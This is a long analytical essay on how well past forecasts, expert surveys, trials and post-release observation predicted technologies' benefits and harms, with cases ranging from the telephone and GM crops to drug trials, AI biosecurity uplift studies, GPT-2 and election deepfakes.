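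Kott and Perconti (2018) found much greater accuracy in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. A forecast was entirely true if someone, anywhere in the world, had built and tested the system, offered it for sale or used it, even experimentally. Forecasters didn't have to predict when before 2020 a system would appear. Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65, which is roughly the pattern Albright had found.

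The forecasts were less useful than this average suggests. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research succeeds" became a plain prediction. Some forecasts also contradicted each other. One forecaster expected an electromagnetic gun to operate on an aircraft by 2020, while another expected no such guns on aircraft or ground vehicles. An army planner who read both would have had to decide whom to believe.

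Kott and Perconti acknowledge a more serious weakness. They didn't count technologies that appeared but that no forecaster on their list had predicted. Suppose 60 forecasts came true but 200 important military technologies appeared. The forecasters would have a good hit rate but would have missed 70% of what happened. The study's most favourable figure, 89%, is the share of forecasts that pointed to promising areas of active research. But armies decide what to research partly by reading forecasts like these, so the forecasts may have caused some of that agreement. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) nevertheless recommends long-term forecasts to NATO as a guide for managing research.

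A follow-up by one of Fye's co-authors, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, shows that measured success rates depend heavily on which documents are chosen. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took 769 forecasts from 16 documents about technology, population, the economy and the environment. She could check 435 of them, and again applied the 30% rule. About 35% succeeded, and forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did no worse than forecasts for ten. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time, far above the 14% for long-range forecasts in the earlier study under the same rule.

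The rule allows larger errors for longer forecasts. In 1972 a forecaster predicted that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The actual figure in 2000 was about 370, and it reached 380 around 2005. The rule allows an error of about eight years on a 28-year forecast, so this prediction would count as correct.

Mullins also found that forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, and those based on expert opinion only 16%. This gap may reflect one bad report rather than a weakness of expert opinion in general, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single report that the RAND Corporation, another think tank, published in 1964. Success rates varied widely even among documents that used numerical trends, from 20% to 68%. Forecasts about the economy had the lowest success rate of any subject, at 18%, which is discouraging for anyone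 trying to predict a technology's effects on jobs or prices.

| Study | Forecasts checked | What counted as correct | Result | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Albright | 100, from one book | Average rating of 2 or better | About 45% | Vague wording and no rival forecasts to compare |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Event within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond | Late arrival counts as failure |
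| Kott and Perconti | 81, from five sources | System tested, on sale or in use by 2020 | Average score of 0.76 | No count of technologies that forecasters missed |
| Mullins | 435, from 16 documents | Event within 30% of the forecast period | About 35% | 43% of usable forecasts left unchecked |

By 2016 Muehlhauser had begun studying records of past forecasts to learn how far Open Philanthropy should rely on forecasts of ten years or more. In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (Open Philanthropy, 2019), he concluded that surprisingly little can be learned from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to check. For example, a 1964 forecast of a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991 might have come true in any of several decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were,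 and few had reason to expect anyone to check. It's also hard to tell difficult forecasts from easy ones, because there is usually no simple method, such as extending a trend, to compare them with.

Funders also need forecasts on questions that researchers can't score. Muehlhauser says most of the forecasts Open Philanthropy's staff made about their grants were imprecise, because what mattered most to a decision was nearly impossible to state precisely.

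The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these faults by asking experts for probabilities on carefully worded political and economic questions. People often cite his work as showing that experts do little better than chance five years ahead, though Muehlhauser found that accuracy declined less than he had assumed. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts of up to 25 years. Specialists were better than well-informed generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Expertise can therefore help over 25 years, at least where change is slow and the requirements are well known.

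These studies contain almost nothing about whether a technology would be good on balance. Kahn and Wiener could forecast cheap communication without saying what people would do with it. Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, whose harm matters most. Mulder writes in *Technology & the Future* that the big American post-war think tanks rarely asked whether a technology was desirable, because they assumed that society as a whole would gain.

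Even a forecast of whether a technology will arrive can fail because people decide it is harmful. The United States tested nuclear explosives for excavation but gave up the programme in the 1970s, partly because the public feared radioactive contamination. An engineer in 1967 could have correctly judged that the method worked and still wrongly predicted that it would be used.

### What a technology will do to society

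*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Knowing a lot about technology in general helped only weakly, if at all, and expertise in the particular field made no difference.

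Effects are harder to predict partly because each one can depend on how people responded to the one before. Mulder gives the contraceptive pill as an example. It made contraception more reliable, which led to greater sexual freedom, then to more venereal disease, and eventually to many people using condoms again. A forecaster who has a 70% chance of getting each of these four steps right, given that the earlier ones were right, has a 24% chance of getting all four right.

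In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool collected predictions of the telephone's social effects made between 1876 and the Second World War. Some were very good. In 1878, when people mostly used telephones in pairs joined by a private wire, Alexander Graham Bell told potential investors that wires from homes, shops and factories would meet at a central office, where staff could connect any two of them, and that other lines would link the cities.

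According to Elon University's summary of the predictions in Pool's book, people also expected the telephone to strengthen democracy, help grassroots organisers, let people move out of cities and change how wars were fought. Elon University adds that people later predicted almost the same things about the internet. This makes the successful predictions less impressive, because if people predict much the same about every new way to communicate, some of it will come true whether or not anyone understood the particular technology.

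Other predictions failed. Journalists and reformers expected the telephone to defeat crime because victims could call the police at once, but criminals could use telephones too. In 1879 William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee that Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of errand boys.

Many people also thought that the telephone would be used to broadcast entertainment. American Heritage's *Hindsight Foresight and No Sight* describes a telephone newspaper that Theodore Puskas started in Hungary in 1893. It offered news, stock prices, lectures and concerts, and eventually had more than six thousand subscribers. The people who expected this were right that families would want news and concerts at home, but radio brought them to most households. A funder interested in the social effects of broadcasting could have learned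 something from their forecast, even though an investor who relied on it to buy shares in telephone companies would have lost money.

Pool thought that the best forecasters combined technical knowledge with an understanding of the market. Unlike journalists and reformers, Bell and the early telephone company managers had to work out what a service would cost and who would pay for it, which kept their predictions realistic.

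This explanation is plausible, but those managers also had the power to make their predictions come true. Bell's letter was a business plan as well as a forecast. Preece's employer later controlled most of Britain's telephone system and was slow to expand it, which made his low expectations more accurate than they would otherwise have been. Someone with the same knowledge but without that power may predict less accurately.

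Knowledge of the technology and the market is also a poor guide to harm. Midgley and his employer had both, but they were badly wrong about the safety of leaded petrol. The people Pool would trust to predict how a technology will spread often have the most to lose from admitting that it does harm.

Pool's material also shows why it can be hard to weigh a technology's effects even in hindsight. Telephones helped people to live and work outside the city centre. But in 1908 John Carty, chief engineer of AT&T, argued that they had also made skyscrapers possible, since without them no building would have had enough lifts for all the messengers. Both effects were probably real. To judge whether the telephone was good or bad for cities, one would have to decide which effect was larger and whether crowded cities are good.

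### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1972 the US Congress set up an office to judge the effects of technologies early enough for Congress to act on them. Some supporters of technology assessment wanted an early warning system that would increase the public benefits of technology and reduce its risks. Emilio Daddario, the congressman behind the law, described assessment more modestly, as a balanced appraisal for policymakers that set out the consequences of each course of action.

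By 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment had produced about 750 reports, on subjects from lie detectors to genetic engineering. Mulder says that Daddario, the office's first director, tended to avoid controversial subjects so as not to upset Congress, which could close the office at any time. The office later earned an excellent reputation under a different director, but Congress closed it to save money.

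The office's good reputation doesn't show that its forecasts were accurate, and nobody seems to have scored them as systematically as Albright scored Kahn and Wiener's. A few of its reports made claims that are easy to check. In a 1984 paper for the office on Reagan's proposed missile shield, the physicist Ashton Carter concluded that a perfect or nearly perfect defence was too remote a prospect to be the basis of national policy. More than forty years later, no country has one. Kahn and Wiener had listed a less ambitious defence as very likely by 2000, so the office judged this subject better, though it had 17 more years of evidence.

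The office did worse on timing. In 1982 it estimated that at least two thirds of American mail could in principle travel electronically, and that the Postal Service's mail volume would probably peak within ten years. Volume peaked in 2006. The forecast failed by the 30% rule, but the report was still a better guide to the future than the assumption that mail would grow for ever.

Both reports were mainly about what would happen. When the office discussed what to do, it usually gave the arguments for and against several options without recommending any. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that this neutrality was a strategy for surviving among politicians who disagreed. It worked for over twenty years, but it left few overall verdicts to compare with later events.

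An office in this position also has good reasons to choose easier questions. A committee drafting a law wants a report before it votes, and analysts can defend their work more easily if they have data from a technology already in use. A report on what an unbuilt technology might do in thirty years has little data behind it and can offend people on every side. Congress could have told the office to take on such questions anyway, but its members face elections every two or six years and had little to gain from doing so.

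### Surveys about good and bad outcomes from AI

Surveys are one of the few places where experts do give an overall verdict. The 2008 survey that Beckstead used in his model asked only about disasters. In 2012 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers about good outcomes as well. They asked them to imagine a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among five possible consequences for humanity. On average, the 29 who replied gave these weights:

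| Outcome for humanity | Average weight |
| --- | --- |
| Extremely good | 20% |
| On balance good | 40% |
| More or less neutral | 19% |
| On balance bad | 13% |
| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 8% |

In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, written as evidence for the British government's chief scientific adviser, Beckstead and Ord (2014) advised readers not to take these figures at face value. (They attribute the weights to the median respondent, but Müller and Bostrom reported them as averages.) AI researchers are experts in building AI systems, not necessarily in how radical progress would affect society, and past predictions about AI had a mixed record. The percentages described how confident people felt and couldn't be precise estimates of an objective chance. Only 29 of the 100 replied, so the respondents may not have represented the field.

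The low response rate could have distorted the result. The average for the whole group would have been about 2% if the 71 researchers who did not reply had all given the extremely bad outcome no weight, and nearly 17% if they had all given it 20%. The result also depended on whom Müller and Bostrom asked. They put the same question to three other groups, including people at conferences on the theory of AI, and the average across all four groups was 18%.

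The objection about confidence is not very damaging, because a weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is also reporting how confident she is. People rely on her because they can check whether it rained on about 70% of the hundreds of days on which she gave that figure. The bigger problem is that the respondents had no such record for the arrival of advanced AI, and nobody can have one, because it will happen at most once.

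Beckstead and Ord compared the survey with a 2009 meeting of about 20 leading AI researchers, who doubted that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. The pair criticised the group for not explaining its reasons and not inviting anyone who disagreed. They concluded only that nobody could rule out a genuine risk, and that governments should look into it further. That conclusion seems about right for the evidence they had, and it would hold whether the true average was 2% or 17%.

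*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. About 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

Grace and colleagues' sample was almost a hundred times larger than Müller and Bostrom's group of leading researchers, but the response rate was lower, at about 15%. The answers also changed with the wording. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Among other respondents, who were asked for the chance that this would happen because people were unable to control AI, the median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it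 can't be more likely. Wording wouldn't affect researchers with settled estimates so much, and an average of thousands of unsettled estimates can look much more certain than any of them.

In 2024, the Pew Research Center found that 56% of the 1,013 AI experts it surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. The experts may be more hopeful because they know more, or because people who expect a technology to do good are more likely to make a career of it. A survey of people already in the field can't separate these explanations.

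### The 2025 forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

For a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It asked them to estimate the yearly chance that humans would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

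The median expert put that chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. The estimate fell to about 0.4% if governments also required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and AI companies put stronger safeguards on their models. These estimates are more useful to a funder than a general verdict on AI, because the experts considered one harm and how much particular defences might reduce it.

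Most participants in the forecast thought that AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The institute collected their answers around the beginning of 2025, and OpenAI released a model called o3 that April. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested o3 and found that it already matched the virologists, at least five years earlier than most of them had predicted.

The forecasts of epidemics remain untested, and one year without such an epidemic is almost no evidence for or against them. Ten years would pass without one 97% of the time if the true chance were 0.3% a year, and 86% of the time if it were 1.5%. Ten such years would therefore favour the lower figure by odds of only about 1.1 to 1. It would take about 190 years without an epidemic to favour it by 10 to 1, and by then both the technology and the risk would have changed.

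The experts put the risk at 1.5% if AI passed the test, but that may not be their estimate now that it has. They were imagining a model that they didn't expect for years, and they may have assumed it would have many other abilities. A model that passes earlier than expected may have fewer of those abilities, in which case 1.5% is too high for it. Or the experts may have underestimated AI in general, in which case 1.5% is too low. Asking them again would show what they think now. Finding out whether AI actually helps an untrained person with the physical work would take a laboratory trial.

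### Using opinions that nobody has tested

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out whom to trust on distant questions by checking who does well on near ones. In 2022 it held a tournament in which experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for months. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and discussion did little to narrow the gap between them.

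By 2025, many of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and both groups had underestimated progress in AI. For example, the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But the institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how worried they were about extinction, so the short-term results gave no reason to prefer either the 3% or the 0.38% estimate.

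A survey can still help a funder who doesn't know which group is right. Suppose a safety measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.1%. Both groups' estimates are well above that, so the funder can go ahead without settling their dispute. If the threshold is 1% instead, the experts' estimate justifies the measure but the superforecasters' doesn't. Asking both groups what they expect to see in the next two or three years if they are right, and recording their predictions in advance, would then be more useful than surveying another thousand people who share one group's assumptions, which wouldn't settle the dispute.

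## Experiments on prototypes and observation after release

Once a prototype exists, researchers can measure effects that forecasters could only guess at. They can give it to some people and not to others, or use it on half a field, and compare outcomes. A good test produces fairly reliable results for the people and conditions it covers. A funder still has to judge whether those results will hold when millions of people use the technology for years, often in ways the researchers didn't try.

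### Herbicide-tolerant crops on British farms

In the late 1990s seed companies hoped to sell British farmers beet, maize and oilseed rape genetically engineered to survive a broad-spectrum herbicide, which kills nearly all plants. Farmers could then spray the whole field while the crop was growing. Conservationists worried that this would kill too many weeds. Many insects live on weeds, and farmland birds, which were already in decline, eat both the insects and the weed seeds.

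The government paid for a large experiment, the Farm Scale Evaluations, before deciding whether to allow commercial growing. It ran from 2000 to 2002 (Champion, May and colleagues, 2003, *Crop management and agronomic context of the Farm Scale Evaluations*). Farmers grew each crop in about 60 fields, each divided into two halves (Heard, Hawes and colleagues, 2003, *Weeds in fields with contrasting conventional and genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*). One half had a conventional variety, which the farmer managed as usual, and the other had the modified variety and its herbicide. Both halves had much the same soil, weather and history, so a difference between them probably came from the crop and how the farmer controlled its weeds. Comparing whole farms would have been much less reliable, because some farms are weedier than others.

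The fears were justified for beet and rape. Late in the season the modified halves had fewer weeds, and the weeds that survived weighed between a third and a sixth as much as those in the conventional halves and shed correspondingly fewer seeds. Afterwards, the soil held about 20% fewer weed seeds. But the modified halves had more weeds until farmers first sprayed the broad-spectrum herbicide, so anyone who had stopped counting then would have concluded that the modified crops were better for wildlife.

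Maize gave the opposite result. The modified halves had more weeds all season, and these shed 87% more seed. Most conventional maize growers used atrazine, a herbicide that stays active in the soil and killed more weeds than the one used on the modified maize. Genetic modification therefore affected wildlife only by letting farmers switch herbicides, and the effect depended on how well the new herbicide killed weeds compared with the one it replaced.

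Britain's trials of genetically modified crops supported different conclusions for different crops. In January 2004 ACRE, the committee that advises the British government on releasing modified organisms, advised that growing the modified beet and rape as in the trials would harm weed populations and probably farmland birds, while growing the maize would not, according to the European Commission's research news service CORDIS. The trials did not give one answer for the technology as a whole, and Times Higher Education's *Largest ever GM crop trials deliver inconclusive results* (2003) reported that they had failed to establish whether it was better or worse for the environment.

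In the results for winter oilseed rape, published in 2005, the total number of weeds hardly differed between the modified and conventional halves of the fields. But at harvest, broad-leaved weeds weighed a third as much in the modified half, and grasses weighed three times as much. A single total can therefore mislead, because broad-leaved weeds are the more important food for many insects and birds.

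The comparison for maize soon went out of date because the European Union had decided to phase out atrazine. According to BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004), a parliamentary committee called the comparison invalid in March 2004 and wanted no commercial planting until researchers had tested the modified maize again. ACRE's *Response to the report of the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee* (2004) cited a new analysis of the conventional fields where farmers hadn't used atrazine or its relatives. Weeds there had fared about as well as in the modified maize. So the modified maize was probably no worse for wildlife than what would replace atrazine, but it had lost much of its advantage. ACRE accepted that it needed more information on this.

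The committee of MPs also wanted trials lasting at least four years. ACRE replied that the results had been consistent across years and places, and that the government could withdraw the seed if monitoring later revealed a problem. This is close to Collingridge's advice to choose technologies that people can still change once the harms appear. Withdrawing the seed works for a decline in weeds, which would take years and which ecologists could detect, but less well for a change that outlasts the seed. One such change is herbicide resistance, which no experiment that follows a field for a season or two could have measured. In countries that adopted such crops on a large scale, many farmers relied on one herbicide, glyphosate, year after year, and after about twenty years at least 34 weed species had developed resistance to it.

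Nobody found out how well the British results predicted the effects of wide use. According to Farmers Weekly's *Committee slams GM decision*, the government decided in favour of growing the maize just four days after the MPs' report. It attached conditions, and three weeks later Bayer, which owned the maize, gave up its plans, saying the conditions made the crop uneconomic.

### How often promising medicines fail

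The crop trials tested a predicted harm. Drug trials are the best evidence of how often a predicted benefit is real, because companies have tested thousands of drugs under similar rules. A drug that enters human trials has usually done well in cells and animals, scientists have a theory of how it works, and a company is about to spend a great deal of money on it.

Most of these drugs still fail. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021), from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, covers trials from 2011 to 2020. About 52% of drugs passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety. Only 29% of those passed the second, which is usually the first serious test of whether the drug works. Of the drugs that passed the second, 58% passed the large trials of the third phase, and American regulators approved 91% of the drugs submitted to them. Multiplying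 these rates gives a drug entering the first phase about an 8% chance of approval. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2019) puts the figure at about 14% for an earlier period, using a method that fills in trials missing from the records.

Some of these drugs might have been useful, since companies also abandon drugs that would sell badly. But poor sales prospects explain only a minority of failures. Richard Harrison reviewed failures in phase II and III trials from 2013 to 2015 and found that 52% happened because the drug didn't work well enough and 24% because of safety problems.

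Some kinds of early evidence predict success much better than others. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) found that a drug was 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence already linked its target to the disease. A funder who can't run a trial can still check whether the evidence comes from people or only from mice.

A trial can also make a harmful treatment look beneficial if it measures a risk factor instead of the harm itself. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with these irregularities were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers randomly assigned patients to one of two of these drugs or a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died within about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

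Even a good trial is too small to reveal rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 cases among a million users. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new medicines that American regulators approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them, or 32%, regulators later issued a serious safety warning or the manufacturer withdrew the drug. Only three were withdrawn, so the trials had mostly identified drugs worth having but had missed some of the harm.

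These rates don't transfer directly to other technologies, because human biology is unusually hard to predict, whereas a new bridge that passes its engineering tests will nearly always stand up. But they do show that a plausible mechanism, good early results and confident experts are not enough to establish a benefit.

### When researchers test a stand-in

Researchers often test a substitute for the real situation because the real one is too slow, expensive or dangerous. Schlicht and Morris (2017), in *Estimating the risk associated with transportation technology using multifidelity simulation*, used a driving simulator to study a phone display that shows drivers the speed limit. People drove about 6% over the limit with roadside signs, whether or not they also had the display, but 24% over when the display replaced the signs. A highway department considering removing signs to save money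 could learn this beforehand.

Schlicht and Morris also found that speeds in the simulator were fairly similar to those on real roads. This makes the result more believable, but they could compare only driving with ordinary signs, because no real road yet relied on the phone display. Drivers might get used to the display after a month, or behave differently on real roads, where speeding could kill them.

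The gap between a stand-in and the real task was large in biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 people with little biological training difficult problems to solve at a computer, such as finding the fault in a virology experiment. Those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models often did even better on their own, so people weren't getting the most out of them.

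Making a biological weapon, however, requires physical work in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial of that work with many of the same models. They assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours a day on tasks that used harmless materials but resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

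The main outcome was how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 40% and 19%, respectively. Experts and superforecasters in a companion survey had expected 27% and 12%, so the respondents overestimated both how easy the work was and how much AI would help.

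The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The crop trials, however, had more than enough fields for their purpose, according to *Ecological plasticity governs ecosystem services in multilayer networks*.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks, including pipetting and measuring RNA. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success less likely or much more likely. This is weaker evidence than the planned comparison because they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and because it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform estimates for another.

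The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. These leads are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a small early lead will reappear at later steps. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, but even that difference could be due to chance.

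The trial is evidence against mid-2025 models having turned ordinary beginners into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out that they helped. It also measured the average beginner, while the danger may come from a few unusually able and determined people with more than eight weeks to work. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, and anyone trying to make a weapon in secret would first have to get one.

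The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a new analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. It concerns the DNA task, which began with choosing the right pieces from a set of 17. In their last attempt, 27 people in the AI group used a wrong combination of pieces and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 had any chance of success, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Hong and colleagues' earlier figures had suggested that most people failed at the physical work, because 56 were recorded as ordering the right pieces, but many of those 56 had ordered wrong pieces too.

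If all 60 people who ordered materials had received correct advice and succeeded at that rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who got it right may have been more capable to begin with. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they give better answers to badly worded questions. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but measuring how much more would require another trial.

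Nobody seems to have published one yet. The nearest thing is OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, which tests AI systems on 100 routine problems in interpreting laboratory data, without any beginners taking part. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the people with AI access never uploaded a picture, so a model better at reading images would not have helped them unless they had started uploading some.

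### GPT-2 and the misuse that didn't appear

After release, researchers no longer need a stand-in, but they lose control of the comparison. They also see only the misuse that somebody notices.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an AI model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and generate spam, so at first it released only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

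Those nine months are a poor test of the warning, which many people have since treated as a false alarm. OpenAI released the full model on the day of this report, so until then the public had mostly had the smaller versions, although two graduate students had built and released a copy of the full one in August. Some misuse could also have gone unnoticed, because spammers don't disclose their tools and machine-written text carries no label. The staged release may also have prevented some of the misuse OpenAI had warned about.

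GPT-2 could do some of what OpenAI feared. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a version of it to write 1,001 comments for a US government consultation on health insurance in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments the government received, and people he tested could not tell them from human ones. He then told the officials so that they could disregard the comments. Yet no large malicious campaign came to light, even after the full model was available. People who wanted to deceive others could already write their own lies, and GPT-2's text often went off topic.

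The predicted harm arrived a few years later, with better models that anyone could use through a website. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024) describes news sites written almost entirely by AI and paid for by advertising, and fake travel guides on Amazon. OpenAI had been roughly right about the kind of harm, but not about which model would cause it. Much of the harm was also more commercial than political. A funder who had started work in 2019 on ways to trace machine-written text would have been early, which is desirable for a defensive technology.

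### Deceptive media in the 2024 elections

About half the world's population lived in countries that held national elections in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because AI had made convincing fakes easy to produce. Many commentators expected fake videos and recordings to change election results.

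In January thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a faked version of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. But researchers who looked for such fakes found few. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted 16 viral cases during the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined, and found no sign that they had changed a result. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about politics and social issues that its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, and the figure leaves out anything the fact-checkers missed.

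Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world for *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). Half weren't meant to deceive anyone. Some candidates, for example, used AI to translate their speeches. In most of the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan thought someone could have made equally misleading content without AI at little cost.

These studies counted fakes that spread widely enough for someone to notice, which leaves out private messages and conversations with chatbots. None of them measured votes. They are good evidence against the prediction that conspicuous fakes would overwhelm the 2024 elections, but weak evidence about whether AI can change political opinions.

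Experiments suggest that AI can persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to AI models about political questions. The models changed people's opinions most when they made many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

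These results are compatible with what researchers saw in 2024. The models in the later experiments were newer, and a long conversation persuades people in a different way from a fake video. More importantly, the participants had agreed to take part and were paying attention, whereas most voters ignore most political messages. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, and their best estimate of the effect of contact and advertising on voters' choices was zero.

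How much a persuasive AI model affects an election depends on how many voters talk to it. Suppose a conversation with the model changes the vote of 3% of the people who have one. If 2% of voters have such a conversation, 0.06% of votes change, which nobody would notice in the result. If half of all voters have one, 1.5% of votes change, and if all of those votes switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two moves by three points, which is more than the margin in many elections. If both sides use the technology equally well, most of the effect cancels out.

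AI models can therefore be persuasive for years without causing the social harm, which can then appear when people's habits change. To predict the harm, a funder would do better to track how many people ask AI models for political advice, and who controls the answers, than to measure persuasiveness more precisely.

### Marginal risk

The *marginal risk* of a technology is the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing tools:

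marginal risk = expected harm with the technology − expected harm with existing tools alone

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued for comparing AI with existing tools, because many studies of AI misuse had not done so. Leaving out this comparison can be misleading. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 69% of beginners managed to grow human cells with AI help, but 55% managed it with the internet alone. The estimated marginal effect of AI was therefore about 14 percentage points, although the true effect could be larger or smaller. In the 2024 elections, the existing tools for deceiving voters were ordinary video editing, false captions and lying.

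Marginal risk is the right quantity for deciding whether to release or restrict a single technology. It can mislead when a funder applies it to a long series of small improvements. Suppose each new AI model makes a dangerous task 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. Assessors who compare each model only with the previous one may approve them all, even though success is about 2.6 times as likely after ten models as at the start. Assessors can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as what people could do in 2022.

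The existing tools may also be about to go out of use, as the herbicide atrazine was when the maize results came out. To make a useful comparison, assessors then have to predict what people would use if they didn't adopt the new technology.

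## Which research programmes lead to which technologies

A funder who knows which technologies are worth having still has to choose research that will bring them sooner. Public research funding seems to produce inventions, but many aren't the ones the funder intended, and some would have appeared anyway. The funder therefore needs to know which technologies a programme's results will contribute to, and what other people would have done without it.

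### Two studies that worked backwards

In the 1960s two American government agencies traced recent technologies back to the research behind them. One found that nearly all the useful research was meant to solve practical problems, while the other found that most of it was done simply to learn more.

The first study was the Department of Defense's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969). Teams of specialists compared each of 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile and a transport aircraft, with an older system that did roughly the same job. For each improvement, they looked for the events in which somebody had a new idea and tested it, and they described 710 of these events. In a 1967 summary in *Science*, Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected research,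 which scientists do to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem.

The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of undirected research, commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), usually known as TRACES. It covered magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memories), the video recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a way of trapping unstable molecules so that chemists can study them). TRACES went back as far as the 1850s and classified about 70% of the key events as "non-mission" research, done without regard to any application. About 20% were research for a particular application, and 10% were development.

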